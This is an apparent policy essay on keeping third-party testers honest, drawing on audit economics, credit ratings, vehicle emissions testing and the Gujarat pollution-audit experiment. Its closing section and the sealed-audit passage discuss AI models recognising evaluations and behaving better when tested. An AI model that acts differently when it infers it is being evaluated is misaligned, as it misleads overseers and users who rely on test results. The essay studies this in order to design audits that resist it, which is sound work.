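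But if both testers pass everything, they always agree. Each then earns 5.5 per system without doing any work, compared with about 3.8 for careful testing. Paying more when both report a fail does not solve the problem, because the testers can agree to fail everything instead. Strulovici makes the general point that whenever testers are rewarded for agreeing, they can coordinate on reports unrelated to the evidence. Keeping the testers' identities secret from each other makes this harder, but they may settle on "pass" without speaking, because it is the more common result. An overseer that wants a particular answer can also help them coordinate.

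Shared blind spots make agreement between testers an unreliable measure of accuracy, even when every tester is honest. Suppose two of three testers use a benchmark that misses a certain kind of fault, and the third tester finds a fault of that kind. The third tester will disagree with the others most often and come last in a ranking by agreement. Disagreement is therefore more useful as a reason to re-examine the system than as a measure of who was right.

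### Later outcomes

Once a system is in use, the overseer can compare the system's record with what the tester reported. Accidents can reveal faults that no test covered, and the developer and tester cannot easily prevent accidents by colluding.

It can take a long time to learn much about a tester this way. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20 percent chance of causing a visible accident in its first year, and safe systems cause none. An honest tester can expect about one accident per 100 passes, and a tester who passes everything can expect six. But after ten passes, the tester who passes everything has a 54 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 92 percent for an honest tester. An overseer of a small market may need years to tell the two apart.

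This method also makes testers too cautious, because a tester can suffer for a false pass but hardly ever for a false fail.

### The sealed audit

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a way to learn from real use without waiting for accidents. The *sealed audit* is a response to evidence that AI models can behave differently when they infer that someone is evaluating them.

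It relies on a *cryptographic commitment*, a code computed from a message and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the message from the code, and the sender cannot later substitute a different message that fits it. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The developer, or whoever operates the system, fixes its exact configuration and claims that its failure rate in use is below some limit.
2. Before the system handles its first real case, the auditor draws a random sample of the cases to come, for example by their numbers in the queue, and publishes a commitment to the list.
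3. The system handles every case in the ordinary way, with nothing to mark the ones in the sample.
4. Afterwards, independent judges decide whether the system failed in each sampled case.
5. The auditor reveals the list and the random number, so anyone can check that it did not drop awkward cases after seeing the results.

The system cannot behave better on the sampled cases, because it has no information about which cases are sampled. With a limit of 5 percent and a sample of 400, the system passes if it failed at most 11 times.

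In deVadoss's calculations, a system has a true failure rate of 6 percent but fails 60 percent less often on ordinary test cases it recognises. An ordinary audit wrongly passes this system 74 percent of the time if the system recognises all the test cases, and 9 percent of the time if it recognises half. The sealed audit wrongly passes it 0.2 percent of the time.

The same sample also scores the tester who vouched for the system. The tester states a failure rate, and a *proper scoring rule* turns the difference between that rate and the outcomes into a penalty that is lowest, on average, if the tester states the rate it truly expects. deVadoss uses the quadratic rule, which takes the stated rate, subtracts 1 for a failure or 0 for a success, and squares the result. If the true rate is p and the tester states r, the average penalty is

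p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

If a tester knows that the failure rate is 8 percent, its average penalty is 0.0736 for reporting 8 percent and 0.0761 for reporting 3 percent. The difference is only 0.0025, so to offset a bribe of 20 million dollars, the overseer would have to multiply the score by 8 billion dollars. With a sample of 400, an honest tester's pay would typically swing by about 90 million dollars through luck alone, which few testing firms could survive. For low failure rates, the score is therefore more practical as a long-run record for accreditation than as a fine for a single report.

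All of deVadoss's evidence comes from calculations and simulations, which show how the audit behaves under stated assumptions but involve no real AI system. The design fails if the developer controls the judging, because the developer can then declare failures to be successes, and deVadoss has no technical remedy for this. The judges' work must also stay hidden from the system while it handles cases. The commitment hides the list from outsiders, but the auditor who drew it could still sell it to the developer.

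An acceptable overall failure rate can also hide serious failures for a small group. If a system fails 15 percent of the time for 1 percent of its users and 2 percent of the time for everyone else, an audit of 400 cases will pass it 85 percent of the time. deVadoss calculates that the auditor would need about 31,200 cases in all to certify the system separately for the small group.

The sealed audit only works once a system is in real use, so it cannot protect the first people who use it. A principal could run the audit during a limited trial release before deciding on a full release.

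### When is a second inspection worth its cost?

A recheck can improve the principal's decision even if the tester is honest. Suppose the overseer rechecks every pass before release, at a cost of 2 each, and refuses any system that fails. As before, the recheck misses 30 percent of unsafe systems, wrongly fails 5 percent of safe ones and errs independently of the first test. Per submitted system, the value of testing rises from 3.65 to 5.42 and the rechecks cost 1.39, for a net gain of about 0.4. The recheck would not be worth its cost if it missed more than 43 percent of the unsafe systems that got past the first tester, which could easily happen if the rechecker used the same methods as the first tester.

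The case for rechecking is stronger when testers may be corrupt. If 30 percent of them are corrupt, their reports alone are worthless, but rechecking every system they pass gives the principal a net value of 1.5 per system.

A second inspection can also motivate the person whose work it examines. In *Clause for Concern* (2025), Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study a principal who sees a rough sign of quality for free and can pay for a closer look. For example, a client who buys code from an AI service cannot see whether the service used a powerful model or a cheap one. Compiling the code costs almost nothing and gives some indication, while a skilled programmer's review costs more but is more informative. The client has to commit in advance to under what conditions it will order a review and what it will pay for each result.

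In one of their examples, careful work costs the worker 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, and careless work is worth nothing. The principal learns nothing from the free sign, and an inspection costs 1. Without an inspection, the worker has no reason to be careful. If the principal inspects, it pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection and is left with nothing, because the inspection costs as much as the net value of the work.

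Random inspection pushes the principal toward the rare checks and huge payments that Ezra and colleagues dismissed as impractical. If the principal inspects one job in ten and pays 10 when an inspection confirms careful work, it keeps 0.9, and would keep more with rarer checks and larger payments. Garbuz and colleagues prove that, for this reason, there is often no best contract. To rule such schemes out, they suggest requiring, for instance, that the principal never pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. In the example, that rule brings the principal's best result back to zero.

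They also show that the principal seldom needs to inspect after every kind of result. If the worker has n ways of doing the job, some optimal contract has the principal inspect after at most n − 1 kinds of free sign. So if a tester can only test carefully or pass everything, the principal needs to recheck at most one kind of report. If the tester can also fail everything, the limit rises to two, which fits the earlier finding that an overseer may need to recheck some fails as well as passes.

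### Who checks the checker?

All these methods depend on someone else's honesty, whether that person is the rechecker, the judge in a sealed audit or the overseer who plants the cases. A monitor could check that person, but someone would then have to check the monitor.

In his 2007 Nobel lecture, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed closing the chain of monitors into a loop. B monitors A, C monitors how B monitors A, and A monitors how C monitors B, so no one is left unmonitored. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the loop gives monitors indirect control over the people who monitor them, which makes collusion easier.

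Strulovici then studies a chain in which each monitor is a different person, and finds that a guilty monitor can still pay the next one to keep quiet. Suppose a corrupt tester would lose 20 if exposed. The first monitor must receive at least 20 for exposing the tester, or the tester will buy the monitor's silence. But the monitor might then invent an accusation to collect the reward. If the next monitor exposes 70 percent of invented accusations, the penalty for inventing one must be at least 20 / 0.7, or about 29. A guilty monitor would then pay up to 29 for silence, so the next monitor's reward must be at least 29. The required reward keeps growing in this way and reaches about 500 by the tenth monitor.

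No society can pay rewards that grow forever. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in the chain investigates honestly, because each expects the next one not to. The proof assumes that monitors care only about their own payoffs, that neighbours in the chain can always strike a deal, that checks sometimes miss wrongdoing, and that the investigation ends as soon as a monitor reports finding nothing. If someone also checks monitors who make no accusation, Strulovici shows the same result only when the chances of catching the two kinds of wrongdoing add up to less than one. Accurate checks of both kinds may therefore make honest investigation possible.

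The chain can also end at someone who tells the truth regardless of reward. In his 2020 paper, Strulovici notes that a later monitor with only a 10 percent chance of being honest can keep earlier ones truthful, if rewards and penalties are roughly ten times larger to make up for the low probability. Hurwicz believed people who are always honest exist but did not think his loop needed them.

Another way to stop the regress is to use evidence that anyone can re-examine. If an unlimited number of people can repeat a test, the overseer can reward each tester whose report agrees with later findings. Strulovici shows that this can work even if nobody cares about the truth, provided that the overseer pays as promised. It fails if each test uses up some of a limited supply of evidence, even one that starts with 1,000 samples. Nobody can check the test that uses the last sample, so that tester has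 no incentive to report honestly, which removes the incentive for the tester before, and so on back to the first. An overseer should therefore prefer tests that others can rerun on a stored copy of the system.

*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) replaces the chain with a network of auditors who report on one another to a central agency. Honest auditors report correctly, while corrupt ones say whatever suits them and coordinate their lies. The paper proves that the agency can quickly find at least one honest auditor if the number of corrupt ones is less than half the number needed to hide every honest auditor. The number needed depends on the shape of the network. In a long ring where auditors check only their neighbours, corrupting 1 percent of them can be enough to hide all the honest ones.

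Jin and colleagues admit that real corruption is harder to find than this suggests. Honest auditors make mistakes, the central agency may itself be corrupt, and a few powerful bodies may audit one another while nobody else can audit them.

### How the United States inspects financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a working example of an overseer that checks testers. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. Its most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

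The board published its latest results for the six largest firms in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for each firm:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
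| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For the four biggest firms together, the rate fell from 26 to 20 and then to 8 percent. The inspectors looked at 64 audits at each firm in 2025.

An auditor can reach the right answer with too little evidence, so a deficiency does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. A clean result does not prove that the auditor was honest either, because an auditor who deliberately misjudged the evidence might still have a complete file. The inspections are therefore better at detecting poor work than bribery. The rates also do not apply to all of a firm's audits, because the board chooses most of the audits it inspects for their apparent risk and only some at random. A change in how it chooses them could move the rate even if the quality of the work stayed the same. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's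 own body, warns against reading the reports as a full assessment of a firm.

The recent fall is very unlikely to be luck. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of an improvement that large across the four firms occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000. It also calculates that the rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent, instead of 8, if the earlier trend had continued.

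Better auditing is one explanation. EY attributes its result to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. But the board that inspects the firms has also changed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Firms can confidentially challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them. The blog post suggests that some firms had findings removed this way, though it describes this as speculation. It notes that the board dated all four big firms' reports on the same day in 2025, but the 2026 reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, with EY's last.

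Other inspection results do not settle the question. The board still finds problems: according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), it found faults in 66 percent of the audits of brokerage firms it inspected in 2025. But that rate was down from more than 75 percent the year before. Internationally, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a 2025 survey of audit regulators, inspection findings in audits of listed companies had become more common since 2022. Auditors in other countries may have improved less, or their inspectors may have stayed stricter.

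The audit firms are free to show their draft inspection reports to the audit committees of the companies they audit. Comparing the drafts with the published versions would reveal whether the board or the SEC had removed any findings, but not whether the inspectors had become more lenient before writing them. To check that, another body would have to reinspect a random sample of the same audits.

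## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

A tester might stay honest without inspections, because developers will pay for a passing result only if other people trust it, and people would stop trusting a tester known to sell passing results. If this were always enough to keep testers honest, it would hardly matter who hired them.

### When a good name is enough

Reputation deters a bribe only if the tester has enough future business to lose. Suppose a tester examines 20 systems a year and earns a profit of 0.75 on each. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a profit of 15 a year forever is worth 150 today. A developer offers 20 for a false pass, and users learn of 14 percent of false passes. The tester would expect to lose 0.14 × 150 = 21 by accepting, so it refuses. If its profit were 0.5 per system, it would expect to lose 14 and would accept.

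Strausz (2005) shows in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* that honest certification requires high prices, which may even exceed the price that would maximise a monopolist's immediate profit. It also favours large certifiers. If two testers share the 20 systems equally, each has only 75 to lose, and both will take the bribe. If they also compete on price, their profits shrink further. A regulator who licenses more testers to lower prices may therefore make bribery more likely.

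The calculation assumes that the tester sells only one pass. But a tester can lose its reputation only once, so it may prefer to sell many passes together. About five of the 20 systems tested each year are unsafe and fail. Selling passes to all five brings in 100 and carries a 53 percent chance of exposure, for an average loss of 79. The tester's future business would have to be worth about 189 to deter this, compared with 143 to deter a single sale.

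### How an honest certifier can reveal very little

A tester can keep its reputation while telling users little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that learns each product's quality perfectly and never lies, but decides in advance how much to disclose.

Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and only the sellers know what their products are worth. If the certifier publishes the exact value of each product, a seller pays the fee only if its product is worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee is 50, which half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 25 per seller.

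The certifier can instead give every paying seller the same certificate. Buyers assume that a product without one is worthless, so even sellers of poor products need it. Because every seller gets the same certificate, buyers learn nothing about quality and will pay 50, the average value, for a certified product. The certifier can charge almost all of that, earning nearly 50 per seller, twice as much as before.

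If buyers would refuse an average product, the certifier has to exclude enough bad ones to make the certificate worth having. In the running example, a certifier that has a perfect test and is paid for each pass would approve every safe system and about 23 percent of unsafe ones. The result is the same as when the developer designs the test, and the principal gains nothing. The principal can avoid this by setting the pass mark itself or by requiring the tester to publish detailed results.

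Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. This is compatible with Strausz's result because Lizzeri assumes that certifiers cannot take bribes. Competition improves disclosure when testers cannot be bribed, but it weakens the incentive for corruptible testers to stay honest.

### When reputation fails

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models the agencies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. It describes three weaknesses in this market: some investors take ratings at face value, agencies can win business by understating risk, and companies that issue bonds can choose to buy only the most favourable rating. Together, these weaknesses make competition harmful, because a second agency gives issuers another place to seek a favourable rating.

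*Trusting users.* If half of a tester's business depends on users who never hear about its false passes, exposure costs the tester 75 instead of 150. Its expected loss from one false pass falls to 10.5, so the tester accepts the bribe of 20.

Regulation, like trust, can give developers a reason to pay for a pass. If the law requires a report from any licensed tester, developers will pay for a pass even if nobody believes it. A tester then attracts customers by being known as lenient and may lose them if it is known to be accurate. Regulators in many countries use credit ratings in a similar way, as Duflo and colleagues note.

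Reputation is also a weaker deterrent in good times. When the economy is growing, even weak borrowers can repay, so an inflated rating may go unnoticed for years. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when there are also more trusting investors. If the chance that users discover a false pass falls from 14 to 5 percent, the tester in the example needs future business worth 400 to refuse the bribe. So a tester with a long clean record may have been honest, or may have worked when nothing went wrong.

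Test shopping can bias published results even if no tester is biased. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows this for asset ratings, where an issuer that sees several ratings can publish the highest. Issuers gain little by shopping when an asset is simple, because agencies tend to agree about it. They can gain more when it is complex, because agencies disagree more.

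Suppose the true score is 70, each agency's errors average zero, and a typical error (one standard deviation) is 2 points. The highest of three scores then averages 71.7. If the typical error is 10 points, it averages 78.5. With the same 10-point error but only two agencies, it averages 75.6, so adding a third honest agency makes the published score less accurate.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating, and that agencies disclose every rating they produce. Duflo and colleagues report that New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies in 2008 that required payment in advance. Paying in advance removes the incentive to inflate a rating to collect the current fee, but an issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

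### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a valuable reputation to lose. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. The total was roughly half a percent of its worldwide revenue, so it would not have been reasonable for the firm as a whole to risk its reputation for this client.

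However, Enron was a large part of the careers of the partners who ran the account. When an accounting specialist inside Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods in early 2001, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt that December. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and Andersen's clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, by which time little of the firm remained.

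Users did punish Andersen, as the theory of reputation predicts, but too late to protect Enron's investors. The threat of punishment had not deterred the people who made the decisions. All the partners in a large firm share its reputation, but the income from one client may matter most to a few of them.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the oversight board whose inspections the previous section described. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Later rules restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, but American companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

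### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Bond rating agencies originally charged investors. Moody's was already charging issuers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) use this difference in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, which compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

While Standard & Poor's charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds from which the agency could expect higher fees and in lower-quality bonds, where a better rating was worth more to the issuer. Moody's did not change how it was paid, so a general improvement in the bonds cannot explain the result. The comparison does not show which agency was more accurate.

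Duflo and colleagues cite two relevant studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

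*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses the growth of a third agency, Fitch, to study competition among rating agencies. As Fitch gained market share, the ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more favourable and predicted defaults less well. Fitch's market share was not randomly assigned, but the result fits the models in which agencies compete for issuers.

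Making investors pay also has drawbacks. Once a few investors have bought a rating, others can learn it for free, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Skreta and Veldkamp find that letting investors commission ratings reduces the bias but might leave nobody willing to buy any. Investors can also have an interest in the result, for example if they already own the bond. A pool that collects a compulsory fee prevents investors from waiting for others to pay, but then somebody has to choose the tester.

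### Competition among vehicle testers

In many places, car owners must have their cars tested for emissions at a private garage. The owner wants a pass, and a false pass mostly harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million such tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, so they had little room to compete on price, and leniency was another way to attract customers. Bennett and colleagues also find that new garages used leniency to enter the market.

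Owners do seem to choose this way. Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that car owners in California were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Customers who leave after a bad experience help to discipline dishonest mechanics in ordinary repair work, but when a test is for the public's benefit, they also take business away from garages that truthfully fail their cars.

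These studies are observational, so areas with many garages may differ in other ways from areas with few. Gujarat provides the most direct test of what happens when the tested party can no longer choose its tester.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created India's first system of private environmental audits in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor each year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

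As safeguards, the rules required each audit team to have four qualified members and get a new certificate every two years, and limited it to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. In practice, the board considered the audit reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a formal review.

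Low audit prices were a sign of the problem. Properly auditing a typical textile plant would have cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000, or roughly $480. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably took no measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 for treatment. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The treatment changed four things:

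- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

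Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the untreated plants. Auditors did not know this might happen, and the results had no effect on their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned, rechecked and paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
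| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Share of "within the limit" reports that were false | 34% | 8% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

The first three rows of the table cover all pollutants, and "just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The third row follows from the first two if auditors' errors always favoured the plant.

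Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of all readings as within the limit. About a third of the reports that a pollutant was within the limit were therefore false. The treatment reduced these false reports by about 80 percent, but some continued, as the dust readings show.

At untreated plants, 59 percent of the rechecked dust readings were over the limit, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings. Readings can cluster below a limit for innocent reasons, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or the government setting a limit that plants can easily meet. But the rechecks would then have shown the same cluster.

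### The same auditors under two systems

The treatment might have improved the reports simply by attracting more honest auditors. To test this, the researchers looked at audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second.

These firms reported differently at the two groups of plants, which suggests that honesty was not a fixed trait of each firm. Across all firms, auditors were 15 percentage points less likely to report a treated plant's reading as within the limit. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, the difference was 18 points. The firms could measure pollution accurately, and they did so where the incentives rewarded accuracy.

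This comparison uses only the auditors' reports, so real differences between the plants could affect it. A stricter version subtracts the recheck from each auditor's reading. It gives a difference in the same direction, but the sample is smaller and the result is not statistically significant at the usual level.

Screening out dishonest auditors would have done little good in Gujarat if the same firm could be honest at one plant and dishonest at another. Higher pay alone also does not seem to make auditors honest, because the firms that earned extra from treated plants still filed false reports elsewhere.

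### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at untreated ones. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports the reduction as 28 percent.

The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they believed the high readings were genuine.

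The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Plants that had polluted far above the limit cut back, while those slightly above it did not. The board's penalties explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore likely to bring these penalties only for the worst polluters. If the board had never punished anyone, more accurate reports might not have reduced pollution at all.

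A second experiment by the same team supports this. It roughly doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the study's funders, gives the early results. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that too many steps separated an inspection from a penalty.

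*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) gives another reason. The extra inspections were random, while the board normally concentrated on plants it suspected of heavy pollution. The paper's model estimates that an inspection the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This is an argument for an overseer of testers to combine random rechecks with rechecks of the reports it finds most suspicious.

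The researchers tentatively put the cost of the audit reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because their estimate of what plants spent to reduce pollution counts only equipment.

### Which part of the reform worked?

All treated plants received the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would make little sense alone.

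Random assignment stops test shopping, which in the running example can make reports worthless even if only 5 percent of testers are corrupt. It also means testers gain no customers by being lenient. But a developer can still bribe its assigned tester, so the rechecks are needed.

The fixed fee is needed because an assigned tester who loses money on an honest test has a reason to skip the work. Even 45,000 rupees did not make every honest audit profitable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. They doubt higher pay would have achieved much without monitoring.

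Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect. Reported pollution at treated plants fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. Untreated plants showed no similar rise. The new payments applied at all treated plants, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

The threat of rechecks also seems to have made firms report more accurately. A firm's reports on untreated plants improved after a surprise recheck showed it that someone might examine its work there. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

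The payment formula averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the rechecks, counting overstatements as positive and understatements as negative. An auditor could therefore understate one pollutant and offset this by overstating another. Another principal could remove this loophole by averaging the size of each error, whatever its direction.

### How far does the result travel?

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) argued that the experiment proved something obvious, because nobody should expect honest reports from auditors whom the polluter chooses and pays. That system was therefore too easy to beat. He noted that some Indian states already commonly used independent, randomly assigned inspectors for small public works such as school buildings. He thought the study helped mainly by giving reformers inside the board credible evidence to use against internal resistance.

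The criticism is fair as a point about novelty, but the experiment measured how badly Gujarat's formal safeguards failed. Those safeguards had looked reasonable, and plants and auditors had worked under them for years. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The blogger's examples show that this claim was too broad, at least for public works.

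Pollution is unusually easy to check, because two competent people with the same equipment can measure the same chimney a few days apart and compare numbers. Half of the rechecks at treated plants took place within ten days of the audit. When testers have to use judgement, or the product changes between tests, a difference between two reports is weaker evidence of dishonesty, and pay based on accuracy becomes riskier for the tester.

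Plants also knew in advance when the auditor would visit, so they could switch on their filters for the day. Random assignment does not prevent this, because even an honest auditor will record a misleading reading. The reform did not reach the roughly 30 percent of plants that submitted no report in a given year. The dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to report.

Frequent random assignment is expensive if the tester must first spend months learning how a client works. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. Random assignment can also weaken the incentive to become a better tester, since good work no longer attracts customers. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's old market. A principal can preserve this reward by giving accurate testers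 more assignments, as long as the developer has no say in which assignments they get.

The test lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that over a longer period auditors might have begun to collude with the colleges that rechecked them.

### Did Gujarat keep the reform?

The board adopted much of it in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants at random throughout the state, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose who audits which plant. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines required someone to double-check the auditors' work. 3ie, which funded the study, confirms the random assignment in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* and describes a fee set in advance. An official order reproduced in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) shows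 that the board still planned random assignment for 2020–21.

In the state-wide system, plants again pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they do not choose the auditor. This separates paying the tester from choosing the tester, which usually go together. Money from the tested party does little to corrupt a tester if that party cannot withhold it, raise it or send it elsewhere. Letting the tested party choose its tester is more dangerous than letting it pay. Still, paying testers from a pool, which some people also propose for AI evaluators, makes it harder to add a private payment to the official one.

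Later evidence about the quality of the audits is less encouraging. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on large plants such as refineries and power stations. The air pollution data in the audit reports did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not followed up with the auditors about missing data, and the public could not see the reports.

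A mismatch shows that nobody was reliably comparing the figures, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied, because pollution varies from day to day and the national auditor did not say which source was right. The board was also short of staff, with 105 of its 513 posts vacant. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of plants with permits under three pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples the board analysed rose by only a quarter. Rechecks need people every year, even though software can keep assigning auditors at almost no cost.

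No later study appears to have measured the effect of each of the reform's four parts separately, or to have evaluated the state-wide system as carefully as the original experiment. Other governments have copied the cheapest part. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) also selects auditors at random, but it exempts medium-risk plants from routine inspection if they submit an auditor's report each year. The exemption saves the board money but removes inspections that might have exposed a false report.

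In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random, bar auditors with financial ties to a project, and allow the government to suspend or ban those who falsify data. The ministry left auditors' fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is somewhat unclear how widely random assignment will apply. Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms* reports that a government-backed productivity institute will certify the auditors and monitor their performance.

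Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the ministry's rules also need pooled fees, rotation of auditors and repeat audits concentrated on the riskiest plants. Under the rules, a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's, but that helps only at plants an official has visited.

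## What changes when the thing tested is an AI system?

For a plant in Gujarat to look clean on the day of an audit, someone had to switch on its filters. An AI system may change its behavior without anyone's help if something in a task reveals that it is a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*.

An AI system does not need intentions to behave differently when it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares such a system with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

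### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can raise the false-pass rate even if the tester is honest. In the running example, an unsafe system passes 10 percent of the time. Suppose some unsafe systems recognise the test and pass as often as safe ones do. Once these test-aware systems make up about 14 percent of all unsafe systems, the reports are worth nothing to the principal. A recheck that uses similar tests does not help, because these systems recognise the recheck too.

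Current models often recognise tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models in a safety test and in roughly similar real work taken from the logs of an OpenAI programming tool. In 57 to 84 percent of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5 to 24 percent of real cases. OpenAI reports that this ability grows with each generation of models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

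These figures may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic, another AI company, therefore also examines its models' internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice by the model Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that, even with this method, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

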